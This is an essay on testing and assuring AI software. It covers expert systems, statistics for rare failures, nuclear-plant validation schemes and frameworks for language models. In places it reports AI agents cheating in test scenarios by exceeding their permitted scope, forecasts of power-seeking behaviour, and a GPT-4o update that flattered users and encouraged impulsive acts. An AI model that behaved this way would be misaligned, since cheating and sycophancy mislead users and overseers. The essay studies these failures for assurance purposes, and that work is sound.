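Before this study, Rushby had argued in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988) that for many systems the important question is "how badly can it fail?" rather than "how well does it work?". Rushby's related report for NASA, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), separates desired requirements from minimum ones. Preece's ban on dangerously unbalanced vehicle loads is an example of a minimum requirement. Rushby wanted people to be able to specify and objectively test some part of an AI program's performance, even when nobody could define the best answer.

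For a program like the backpack's, Rushby and Crow suggested four minimum requirements:

1. Faults of a specified kind never go undetected.
2. The program never reports a fault that does not exist.
3. Recovery leaves the backpack working, or at least safe.
4. The search for the fault never makes the backpack unsafe.

The endless loop violates the first requirement, and the recovery plan could violate the fourth. The first two requirements are in tension because a program that raises the alarm more readily will miss fewer faults but report more false ones. A desired requirement for the same program might be to identify the faulty side within two seconds in 95 percent of cases. An astronaut would welcome that speed but could manage with a slower answer.

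Average accuracy can show whether a program meets a desired requirement like this one, but it is a poor guide to the minimum requirements because it weights every case equally, however serious the consequences. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 cases with a single command and ten in which a thruster fires without one. A program that gets every single-command case right but misses all ten runaway thrusters scores 99.9 percent. If the tester left out those ten cases, it would score 100 percent.

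A single confirmed failure is enough to show that a program doesn't meet a minimum requirement, but it is much harder to show that it does. A proof can sometimes show this, if the requirement is exact and people understand how the program works. Otherwise the tester has to rely on cases in which nothing went wrong.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a program fails in a share *p* of all cases, and a tester picks *n* cases at random. Each case has a probability of 1 − *p* of success, so the probability that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate that remains possible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes it exactly 5 percent likely:

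(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With no failures in ten cases, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. MYCIN missed no organisms in its ten meningitis cases, but at that confidence level its true miss rate could still have been as high as 26 percent.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
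| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is below 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.999 gives about 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

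These numbers assume no failures. If one case fails, the tester needs about 4,740 cases in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim. If the developers repair the fault, they have changed the program, so strictly speaking the tester has to start the count again.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the program will meet in use, in roughly the same proportions. If a tester had given the backpack program 2,995 cases that all involved a single command, a perfect score would not have shown whether a thruster could fire without one. The cases must also be independent. Three thousand slightly different wordings of one question are closer to a single case than to 3,000, because whatever makes the program fail on one wording may make it fail on all of them.

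For the most critical systems, the required number of cases is too large to test. Aviation regulators expect some failures never to happen in the life of an aircraft type, which engineers usually interpret as less than one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft.

Engineers can avoid some of this testing if they understand how a program works. Rushby and Crow used the backpack program's documentation and rules to sort its inputs into 11 classes. They chose the classes so that the program should get every case in a class right or every case wrong, at least for a given kind of mistake. In principle, testing one case from each class is then enough. One class had no command, another had several, and the other nine had one command with different combinations of working and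 faulty sides.

They checked this by running very large numbers of cases in seven of the classes and two to five cases in each of the other four. The program behaved incorrectly in four of the 11 classes. A random sample of ordinary flights might have included none of the cases in which a thruster fired without a command, but someone sorting the inputs into classes could hardly overlook them.

Testers of a general-purpose model cannot yet do the same. They do not know which requests the model will handle alike, and a change of wording that seems trivial to a person can change the answer. So they have to rely much more on the number of test cases and how well those cases represent real use.

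### What critical-systems engineers ask of AI developers

Rushby later returned to AI safety with Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compared AI developers' safety frameworks with the way engineers establish that critical systems, such as flight controls, are safe. They wrote the paper for a conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute held in Berkeley in November 2024. They describe the engineers' process in eight steps, in simplified form:

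1. Describe the environment, such as the aircraft, its crew and the weather.
2. State what the system must do in that environment.
3. Work out how this could lead to harm.
4. Set safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates and the need for backups.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard from step 3.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the safety requirements.
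8. Present the whole argument and its evidence, so that others can challenge it before anyone relies on the system.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure at step 7, although engineers mostly use slow, simple methods such as code reviews and testing. The failures came from step 5 and the steps that feed into it. Their main example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, a danger its makers had not properly addressed. The backpack's recovery plan had the same kind of weakness, because the program worked as its designers intended but the behavior they intended was dangerous.

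General-purpose models make nearly every step harder. A developer does not know whether a customer will use the model to draft letters or advise a nurse, so steps 1 to 5 largely fall to whoever builds the final product. Steps 6 and 7 are hard because nobody understands in enough detail how a trained model produces its answers. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to the people who build products with it. They also want an open, systematic study of hazards across many possible uses, because the frameworks focused on extreme misuse by malicious people and covered too little of the harm from models that are not very good.

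Bloomfield and Rushby found that none of the company or government frameworks they had examined went beyond weak methods such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers responded to problems by adjusting the model itself, which the two researchers compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They considered a proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI an exception, but even that covered only three of their eight steps.

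Their criticism of red teaming fits the calculation above. Red teamers can find a serious failure quickly because they look for one, and a single success shows that the system doesn't meet a minimum requirement. But if they find nothing, the formula can't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because their requests are not a random sample of what users ask. The result also depends on the red teamers' skill and persistence, which are hard to measure.

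Bloomfield and Rushby instead suggest adding a guard, a separate and simpler program that checks the system while it runs. Engineers define a region in which operation is safe, and the guard keeps the system inside it. For example, a guard for a chemotherapy adviser could block every dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers could verify this guard thoroughly without knowing how the adviser chose the dose, and it would enforce this basic safety limit even if the adviser failed.

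Guards work best where a few measurements are enough to recognise danger. A dose can be checked against a numerical limit, but no comparable limit separates safe from dangerous advice when the advice can be on any subject. Developers can train a second model to screen the first model's answers, which may stop many bad ones, but the second model then needs the same kind of evidence as the first. Guards are therefore more convincing for a model with one defined job than for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything.

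### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A widely used model may answer more requests in a day than its developers could ever test. If one request in a million leads to serious harm, a test of 1,000 requests will probably find nothing, but ten million requests from users will produce about ten harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks.

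An ordinary test records only whether a model's answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimated how likely each request was to produce the harmful behaviour. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so it might refuse a dangerous request once and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying whenever it is asked. Testers can estimate this probability by repeating the request many times, or sometimes by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer. They then have an estimate of the risk for every request, including those that received a safe answer.

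Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-100-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a one-in-100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a one-in-ten chance. A tester can estimate this trend from a small test and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

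The method predicted several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the test contained. It gets much more information from a test with no failures than the formula for *n* successes, which counts every safe answer equally. To do this, it also assumes that the trend among the riskiest requests continues beyond the ones tested.

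Like the formula, the forecast depends on the test requests resembling real ones. It may be too low if users deliberately search for requests that cause failures, or if real use includes a kind of situation that the test did not. The backpack program, for example, went into an endless loop when there was no command. No trend in the single-command cases would have predicted this, because the probability of failure was not rising across them. A forecast also covers only the behaviour that the tester chose to look for.

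### Cheating in 25 scenarios

The security startup Gray Swan tests AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In its public tracker of December 2026, which covers 25 scenarios, agents cheated in 0.8 percent to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the agent.

The gap between the ends of this range is wide enough to matter to someone choosing an agent for unsupervised work. But the rate of cheating in ordinary use also depends on how often tasks offer an opportunity to cheat and how tempting it is, so a rate of 0.8 percent in these tests does not mean that an agent cheats in eight of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. If one task in 100 resembled the test scenarios and the rest offered no opportunity, an agent with a rate of 0.8 percent would cheat 80 times over a million tasks a day, and an agent with a rate of 62.8 percent would cheat 6,280 times. The share of one in 100 is invented,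 and an estimate for real use would need a measured figure.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where a model cheats. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a rate of 0.8 percent could mean that the model cheated occasionally in all of them, or that it cheated in 20 percent of runs in one and never in the others. The second pattern would be more worrying for a company whose work resembled that scenario.

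Repeating the scenarios more often gives a more precise rate for those scenarios, but it doesn't test the model in new situations. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a model would face, and it never cheated in any of them, it could still be prone to cheat in up to 11 percent of such situations. Scenarios that testers designed to give models a chance to cheat are not a random sample, so this figure would be only a rough guide.

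The measured rates may also miss some cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI used a language model to search records of its own tests for cheating, and described the resulting rates as lower bounds because the language model might miss some cases. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported from similar records, but still warned that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

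Finally, a rate gives a harmless shortcut the same weight as a dangerous act. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could get worse even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. To learn how badly an agent can fail, testers would therefore also have to record the most harmful thing it did in each scenario.

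## Nuclear power and matching the tests to the risk

Engineers usually decide how much to test a program based on the harm it could do, because testing every program as thoroughly as a flight control system would cost too much. In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, funded a scheme of this kind for expert systems. They hired the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which produced the eight-volume *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (1995). *Validation of knowledge-based systems* describes the project as the largest of its kind in North America.

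### Two advisers for reactor emergencies

Power companies worried about software errors because, according to EPRI's edition of the user's manual, such errors could cause safety problems or keep a plant from running. The NRC had a more direct interest, because its own staff used an expert system.

SAIC tried out its methods on two real programs, which it called System A and System B. System A helped operators of boiling water reactors, which make steam in the reactor itself, choose and follow the right emergency procedure. SAIC worked with an early general version, and the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan installed a version adapted to its own reactors. System B was for pressurised water reactors, in which hot water from the reactor makes steam in a separate circuit. The NRC's reactor safety team used it at the agency's emergency centre to monitor a plant's critical safety functions, such as controlling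 the nuclear reaction and removing heat.

SAIC first examined how well 153 testing techniques for ordinary software suited expert systems. NRC reports that they worked well for every part except the knowledge base. This is unsurprising because parts such as the inference engine and screen display are ordinary programs. SAIC also listed 52 types of defect and judged that each could be detected by at least 21 techniques. These judgements do not show how often a technique would detect a defect.

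The knowledge base needed its own methods, as SAIC had expected. *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications*, an early outline of the project, identifies certification of the knowledge base as the major concern.

### One adviser's path through the grading

SAIC sorted programs into three classes by how complex they were and how serious a failure would be. Class 1 needed the most stringent testing and Class 3 the least. The tester also had to identify the stage of development (requirements, design or finished program) and the part to test next. The tester used these answers to choose one of 16 packages of methods. According to EPRI, each package set out which methods to use and in what order, what assurance each gave, what qualifications the testers needed, and when to accept or reject the system.

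Suppose a power company has written an expert system that advises operators of a pressurised water reactor on what to do when the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop. It would probably belong in Class 1, because bad advice could leave the reactor with no way to remove its heat and the program has several hundred interacting rules.

Once the program is finished, the company tests the knowledge base first. Its testers look for anomalies, then trace each written requirement to the rules that carry it out. For example, if the program must never tell operators to stop the last working pump, and no rule covers this, they have found a gap. They then test the inference engine, which has its own package, and finally the whole system.

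If the company used the same program only to quiz trainees in a classroom, a wrong answer would do much less harm. The program would probably fall into a lower class and need fewer tests, even though its rules were the same, because a program's class depends partly on how it is used.

Testers can also use the severity of possible harm to set priorities within a program. Lance Miller, one of the SAIC team, had proposed looking for ten kinds of fault in order of seriousness. Faults that could injure someone came first, such as advice to open a spacecraft's airlock when the crew might not be wearing spacesuits, and faults in minor functions came much later. Miller's method works backwards from the dangerous conclusions to the inputs that lead to them. For each numerical condition, it tries up to five values: one at the limit, one just on each side and one far out on each side. A rule with three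 conditions can need 5³ = 125 cases, and one with six can need 15,625. Where this was too many, Miller suggested using only one or three values per condition. A tester could then use the full set only for the rules that matter most to safety.

### Choosing emergencies to test

The last step was to run the whole system through realistic events, which SAIC called validation scenarios. For their volume on these scenarios, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller contacted 11 organisations and read 29 documents to find out what the industry did. They found no standard for how many scenarios to use or which ones. Across 39 validations, the number of scenarios ranged from two to about 3,860, and most validations used between 10 and 70.

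They ranked the possible sources of scenarios by how closely each resembled a real plant.

| Source, in order of preference | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements from working plants | Show how a real plant behaves | Instruments drift or fail, and most data come from normal operation |
| Experimental facilities | Have many calibrated instruments | Are usually much smaller than a real plant |
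| Textbook calculations | Follow from physical laws | Are usually too simple |
| Another validated program | Can cover events with no measurements | May have faults of its own |
| Cases from licensing rules | Cover accidents that concern the regulator | Make deliberately pessimistic assumptions |

SAIC wanted testers to take as many scenarios as possible from the top of the list and move down only when these ran out or left part of the program's intended use untested. The exception was licensing cases, since testers were to include any that applied. After a small change to a program, testers were to start by rerunning some of its old scenarios.

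The company could start testing the imagined pump adviser with three scenarios. The first is the accident at the Davis-Besse plant on 9 June 1985, when the plant lost both its main and auxiliary supplies of water to the steam generators. The second is the burst pipe at Surry in December 1986, and the third is the standard licensing case for a loss of this water. Mirsky and colleagues included all three among their 26 scenarios for System B. Their set for System A had 16, six from real events and ten from licensing rules.

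Sixteen scenarios are very few for a program that people will rely on in an emergency. Even if they had been a random sample of emergencies and System A had passed them all, its true failure rate could have been as high as 17 percent. However, Mirsky and colleagues intended the scenarios as a final demonstration on events known to be difficult, rather than as a sample. The demonstration was meant to follow other tests of the program's rules and its response to bad inputs.

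The criteria for passing were also loose. Testers were supposed to accept a program if its results were "reasonably close" to the reference, and reject it if they differed significantly without an adequate explanation. Mirsky and colleagues gave no figure for "reasonably close", and they found that only an experienced nuclear engineer could make the final choice of scenarios. A company could use the scheme to decide how much effort to make, but it still needed expert judgement to decide whether the result was good enough.

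There was also the least evidence for Class 1, where the risk was greatest. Nearly all the programs in the survey were in Class 2, and Mirsky and colleagues admitted they were less confident in their advice for Class 1.

Mirsky and colleagues also proposed a faster method that nobody had yet tried. A separate program would follow a path through the rules and describe in words the state of the plant, the rule that applied and what the operator should do. An engineer would read the description and mark anything that looked wrong, without needing the real system or a plant simulator. To find rules that were too broad, the program could add a condition and check whether the engineer objected. They thought this could cover dozens or even hundreds of situations in the time one full scenario took.

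### SAIC's experiment with planted faults

SAIC also tested its methods for checking a knowledge base by planting faults in Systems A and B. The NRC calls this the first known experiment of its type on any verification or validation method. It took three days and involved twenty people from three nuclear power companies, the NRC's training centre, the University of Maryland, the contractor EG&G Idaho and SAIC. Ten worked on each system, and all twenty learned four methods, which involved either tracing requirements to rules or inspecting the rules directly.

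Half of each group worked by hand. The other half also received results from two checking tools. One, VERITE, was an improved version of the COVER checker. The other, MetaCheck, was hypothetical, so SAIC simulated the results that a more advanced checker might give if it had extra engineering information about the systems.

According to Preece, groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, took 18 percent less time and reported half as many faults that were not there. Groups using VERITE found 59 percent of the planted faults, and groups using MetaCheck found 69 percent.

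These figures imply that people working by hand found only about a third of the faults, even though they were trained and used the best manual methods SAIC knew. This is some of the clearest evidence against relying on a specialist's read-through, as many developers of expert systems did.

The comparison between the tools is weaker, because only ten people had help from a tool and differences between individuals could explain much of the ten-point gap. MetaCheck's 69 percent also shows what a checker might achieve if someone could build it and supply the engineering information. Even with MetaCheck, people missed almost a third of the faults. Preece points out that SAIC did not compare using the tools to running test cases, so the experiment cannot show whether test cases would have caught the rest.

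### AI in a general safety standard

Other industries also graded risk. The international standard IEC 61508, first published in the late 1990s, sets four "safety integrity levels" for electronic safety systems in many industries. At the strictest level, a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent demands without a failure.

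The standard rates software techniques for each level. Its 2010 edition lists the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at the three stricter levels and makes no recommendation for or against it at the lowest. Engineers can still use the technique if they justify it to their assessor. The entry is narrow and was written with rule-based programs in mind, so it is little help in deciding whether a language model could advise an operator.

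ISO/IEC TR 5469, a companion technical report from 2024, covers AI more broadly. It sorts AI by how much it affects safety and by whether engineers can check it with existing methods. An AI component that makes safety decisions itself therefore needs much stronger evidence than one isolated from the safety functions. The report's guidance is not binding, so it does not change the entry in IEC 61508.

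### GAINE, a framework for language models in nuclear power

In July 2026, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research laboratory, presented a scheme for choosing tests of language models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) adapts GONUKE, an earlier guide to testing control rooms with the people who use them. GAINE divides a model's life into four phases and lists three types of evaluation for each. The table gives the main question for each combination.

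| | Data | Development | Deployment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are the data correct? | Are the model and its training correct? | Does the system work as intended, within its limits? | Does it still do so? |
| Validation | Do the data represent real use? | Does the model do the task correctly? | Does it work for users doing real tasks? | Does it still work for them? |
| Benchmarking | Are the data as good as other data? | Is the model better than earlier versions and competitors? | Is the system better than the last release? | Has performance drifted? |

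Each of the 12 combinations has an automated version and a human version. During development, for example, a program can compare several models' scores, and specialists can compare the models' answers in pairs. Boring and colleagues consider human judgement essential where no objective measure of a correct answer exists, where a mistake could affect safety, and where a plausible answer may mask gaps in a model's knowledge.

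GAINE keeps much of the older approach. It separates verification from validation, covers all of development and matches the amount of testing to the risk. A small model with a narrow use unrelated to safety may need only a few of the evaluations, while a safety-critical model may need them all.

The attention to data is a larger change. SAIC could inspect rules that specialists had written, but a language model learns from documents, so errors and gaps in those documents matter more. Benchmarking is also new compared with GONUKE. GONUKE's third type of evaluation was drawing out what experienced operators knew. Boring and colleagues want to bring that back in a later version, because people who build language models for expert work still need to learn what the experts know.

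One example is Pantheon, a project in which the laboratory is digitising records from 52 historic research reactors. Many of the records predate any standard classification system, so specialists have to sort them before automatic checks can begin.

The other example is MIRACLE, a small language model that finds and summarises documents in the NRC's public archive. The laboratory checked that the archive's categories matched the way people use them, tested the model on general and nuclear questions, and compared different versions, including one in which nuclear knowledge replaced general knowledge and one that had both. The automatic scores did not always agree with users' judgement, and a model could score well and still have weaknesses in real use. Boring and colleagues give no figures for this, but it fits the Oxford-led study in which members of the public did much worse than the models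 they used.

Both examples involve finding and organising documents, so they do not show how GAINE would work for a model that advised operators in an emergency. GAINE is also much less specific than SAIC's packages. It names families of evaluation but not particular tests, and it has no risk classes or pass marks. Boring and colleagues plan to add guidance on specific measures. Until they do, two companies could both follow GAINE and test the same model very differently.

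### One model with many uses

SAIC could grade System A because the system had only one job. A nuclear plant might use a single language model to write quiz questions for trainees, search old maintenance records and suggest steps in an emergency. Grading the model by its most dangerous use would lead the plant to test the quiz questions far more than necessary, while grading it by its average use would lead the plant to test the emergency advice too little.

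It makes more sense to grade each use separately, as with the pump adviser in the control room and the classroom. Some evidence would still help with all three uses, such as a test of how often the model invents facts about the plant's equipment. But the emergency adviser would also need testing in its own scenarios, with operators taking part.

This works only if the uses stay separate. An operator in a hurry might ask the records assistant what to do about a failed pump, and the model would probably answer. An expert system for searching records could not have given advice, because it would have had no rules for this. To keep the assistant in a low class, the plant would have to block such questions and test the block to the same standard as the emergency adviser, because safety would depend on the block.

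A low-risk use can also feed into a high-risk one. If the model leaves a repeated valve fault out of its summary of the maintenance records, engineers may put off a repair, and the valve may fail in an emergency months later. A plant therefore has to grade each use by the decisions people will base on it, even when the task looks like office work.

Updates to a general model are harder still to test, because further training can alter its answers on subjects that the new data never mentioned. A developer therefore cannot tell from the size of an update which uses it will affect. SAIC's reruns of old scenarios relied on an engineer being able to tell which parts of a program had changed and how much. Boring and colleagues similarly suggest that a slight refinement of a well-tested model may need only a limited set of evaluations, but a plant that updates the model to write better quiz questions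 would have to rerun the emergency scenarios too, or keep the old version for emergencies.

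## Why expert systems in use were dropped

Companies abandoned most of the first commercial expert systems within a few years, often while the programs still gave good advice. Users did not want them, developers left, or nobody could keep the rules up to date. By contrast, users liked an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, but OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025 because it flattered them and encouraged bad decisions.

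### The systems in a 1987 catalogue

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on a group of systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. Companies had built them in the early and mid-1980s, when forecasters expected a $4 billion market, roughly ten times its actual size. Between 1987 and 1992, most of the systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If the losses came at a steady rate, about one in five of the remaining systems disappeared each year (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

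According to Gill, many of these systems seemed to have short lives mainly because users did not accept them, the company could not keep the systems' developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed. Gill concluded that these systems were not dropped because they performed poorly or failed to pay for themselves.

Some of these problems make others worse. Anyone can read a rule, but it does not record why its developer chose a particular limit or which other rules depend on it. When the developer leaves, the next person has to work this out before they can safely change anything. Even people who stay forget, as the battery experts for GIBUS did.

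The true survival rate may have been lower than a third, because a company that had closed or disbanded its AI group would have been hard to reach by telephone. The reasons given for dropping systems are less certain than the fact that they were dropped, because someone who worked on an abandoned program may find it easier to blame a reorganisation than the quality of the rules.

Published reports gave a more favorable picture. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* lists 440 systems in use and describes them as indispensable to management. But this count comes from publications, and companies tend to write about a system when it is new. A system described in 1988 and dropped in 1990 would still be counted, so the survey does not contradict Gill's result. *Where are the 'real' expert systems?* (1989), an earlier search of the literature, found few reports of systems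 in actual use, and those few suggested that success depended more on good software practice than on the expert system technology.

Gill's survey covered only commercial systems, so it is weak evidence about safety roles. A power plant might keep a program longer than a bank would because the plant's emergency procedures depend on it, or drop it sooner because every change to the rules requires another round of expensive tests.

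In a safety role, continuing to use an outdated system can be worse than dropping it. Suppose a hospital keeps using a program that recommends antibiotics, but nobody updates the rules. Bacteria become resistant to some of the drugs, and the program still recommends them. Patients would be safer if the doctors had stopped using the program, but a survey like Gill's would count it among the systems that survived.

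### Good advice that few people used

Most medical expert systems never became established enough to be dropped. *Diagnostic Support* (1999), a commentary in a medical computing yearbook, accepts that some diagnostic systems performed about as well as experts and that several were on sale. But no large one was widely used in internal medicine, and many other medical applications had never got past the experimental stage. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* had described much the same situation in 1987.

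In *The Problem of Evaluation*, MYCIN's builders argue that a program's wording, its explanations and its help for confused users are probably as important to its success as the quality of its advice. They also warn that a program may fail if it takes too much of the user's time, even if it does everything else well.

The first version of the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system for petroleum exploration at the oil services company Schlumberger, was ready for testing in 1980 but was too slow and unwieldy. The company finished a new version in 1983. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise*, remark that a system that slows the expert down "has only negative value". A test that compares only final answers would miss this slowness, because a slow program can give the same answers as a fast one.

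Users may also object to how a program changes their jobs. In *Expert Systems Usage*, Gill (1996) found a significant relationship between how a system changed people's tasks and whether they kept using it in the long term. This fitted earlier research on how job design affects motivation. At Digital, for example, XCON took over the repetitive part of checking computer orders. According to Bobrow and colleagues, the technical editors who had done this work got through more orders and were more satisfied because they could concentrate on the interesting problems.

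### ZOG and AIRPLAN on an aircraft carrier

The US Navy tried out a system called ZOG under much harsher conditions, on 28 small computers aboard the new aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. ZOG, from Carnegie-Mellon University, was a network of menus and documents for planning and managing a ship's work. An expert system called AIRPLAN ran as an extension of ZOG. It supported the launch and recovery of aircraft and gave people throughout the ship information about air operations.

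Van Matre, Moy and McCann evaluated the system for the Navy during the carrier's first cruise, from March to October 1983 (*The ZOG Technology Demonstration Project*, 1984). They interviewed and surveyed users and collected usage records from the computers. About 30 people became active users, most of them heads of departments and divisions. These users were generally quite positive about the system and needed no previous experience with computers.

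The equipment caused more trouble. High temperatures, power fluctuations and constant vibration made it less reliable, and the software was unstable. Repairs took more of the ship's technicians' time and more spare parts than expected. Van Matre and colleagues concluded that the hardware was not reliable enough for sustained use on a carrier, but they still recommended that the Navy develop ZOG further.

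Use also changed during the cruise. Before the ship sailed, the project set up standard planning documents for each department, but only about half of these got beyond a skeleton. Users created 95 planning documents of their own during the cruise, including 16 in March, only ten over the next three months, 12 in July and 32 in August.

The jump in August followed an improved release of the software. About midway through the cruise, the ship's management department had also changed the logon so that each user started from a personal page instead of the top of the shared database. Several users said independently that this made ZOG easier to use and let them organise their material in their own way. Van Matre and colleagues acknowledged that two more months of practice might also explain the increase.

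*Inflexible computer systems*, an entry in the Union of International Associations' encyclopedia of world problems, is less favourable. It describes ZOG as doing almost everything its designers intended, yet few sailors used it because they did not follow the Navy's procedures as closely as the software assumed. The rules specified how far apart to keep aircraft coming in to land, but controllers would sensibly bring them closer together if one was short of fuel. The rules also specified who should consult whom, but in practice small groups formed to solve a problem and broke up too quickly for ZOG to track.

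This account cites no sources, so it deserves much less weight than the Navy's evaluation. But the two conflict less than they seem to. Thirty users is very few on a ship with a crew of thousands, and a survey of users leaves out people who avoided the system. Van Matre and colleagues also found that the ship's manual of organisation and regulations, which the designers had planned to use as the framework for everything ZOG did, was unsuitable for that purpose.

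If the encyclopedia is right about the controllers, the case shows why verification is not enough. A tester who compared ZOG's spacing of aircraft with the rule book would have found no fault. To learn whether that spacing was right for a pilot with little fuel, the tester would have had to work through the situation with experienced controllers. The tester could not simply assume the controllers' habits were correct, because bringing aircraft closer together also adds risk, and the test would have to compare that risk with the risk of running out of fuel.

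### XCON's changing rules

XCON lasted much longer than most commercial systems, but it needed constant work. The program took a customer's order for a computer, added or replaced parts to make the order complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. A typical VAX-11 computer had about 90 components, which the customer chose from a database of some 4,000. Digital's three earlier attempts to automate this job with ordinary programming failed, partly because programmers found it hard to see how the pieces of the program affected each other and so could not easily add new knowledge.

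The first prototype of XCON, which Digital tested in early 1980, had about 750 rules. The version that Bobrow and colleagues described in 1986 had about 3,500, after more than 50 person-years of effort. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day.

Many of these changes had nothing to do with mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues broke down some 2,500 rules that Digital added to the original system:

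| Purpose of the new rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of existing knowledge | Just under 40% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| New tasks, such as planning cables and floor space | About 15% |
| Minor refinements | 10% |

About half of the new rules therefore improved how XCON did its original job, and the rest expanded that job. Even a perfect knowledge base would have gone out of date when Digital released its next computer. By December, XCON would have been noticeably different from the program tested in January.

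Digital nearly cancelled the project three times. The name "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert, and they were disappointed when the prototype kept making mistakes. The project survived partly because the company organised how those mistakes were corrected. A group sorted the reported problems by cause: wrong data about a part, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order itself, and misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem. For each of the first four causes, a particular person was responsible for getting the right information and changing the system.

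XCON also saved money. It configured more than 97 percent of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than before. Customers didn't pay until their computers were working, so a missing part delayed Digital's income as well as the customer's work. Bobrow and colleagues considered maintenance expensive but well worth the cost. Digital therefore had a strong reason to keep the people and the budget that many companies in Gill's survey lost.

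But the rules became steadily harder to change. By 1987, Digital was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language it had designed to make maintenance easier, even though XCON still performed satisfactorily. Scoring the quality of XCON's answers would not have shown why Digital needed a successor.

### How a new rule breaks an old answer

Correcting XCON sometimes meant redesigning a whole set of rules, because a new rule interacted with existing ones. As an invented example, suppose a cabinet has six slots for circuit boards, and the program fills them in order. Digital releases a new board that gets very hot, so an engineer adds a rule to leave the next slot empty after any board that uses more than 50 watts.

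The engineer tests the rule on an order for the new board, and the program correctly leaves a gap. But an older board uses 55 watts and has never needed a gap, because it has its own fan. An order for that board and five others used to fill one cabinet exactly. Now the program leaves a gap for the older board too, so the order takes seven slots and the program adds a second cabinet that the customer does not need. The new rule works as intended for the new board and the old rules have not changed, so only testing an old order would reveal the mistake.

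MYCIN's builders proposed rerunning a library of old cases after every change, which would catch this problem. In the example, the library would contain the order for six boards and its correct answer, one cabinet. After adding the cooling rule, the engineer reruns the library and sees that the answer has changed to two cabinets. The engineer can then restrict the rule to boards without a fan and rerun the library. A computer can compare the old and new answers, so a specialist needs to review only those that differ.

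The method finds only damage that affects orders in the library. If a change breaks one order in 1,000, a library of 500 random orders has only a 39 percent chance of containing a broken one, by the same formula as for clean test records. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 2,995 orders. In a safety role, developers would do better to add dangerous cases deliberately, along with every case that has exposed a failure.

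The library also goes out of date. When Digital replaced an old part with a new one, XCON's answers for many old orders were supposed to change. An engineer would then have to separate the intended differences from the mistakes and save the new answers. Similarly, when a better drug appears, a medical program that still recommends the old one would pass the old test. With half of the rules changing every year, keeping the library correct becomes a substantial job, and it needs the same few people who understand the rules.

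### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with changes that worked separately but not together. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised that this could endanger people who had mental health problems or depended emotionally on the model.

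By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

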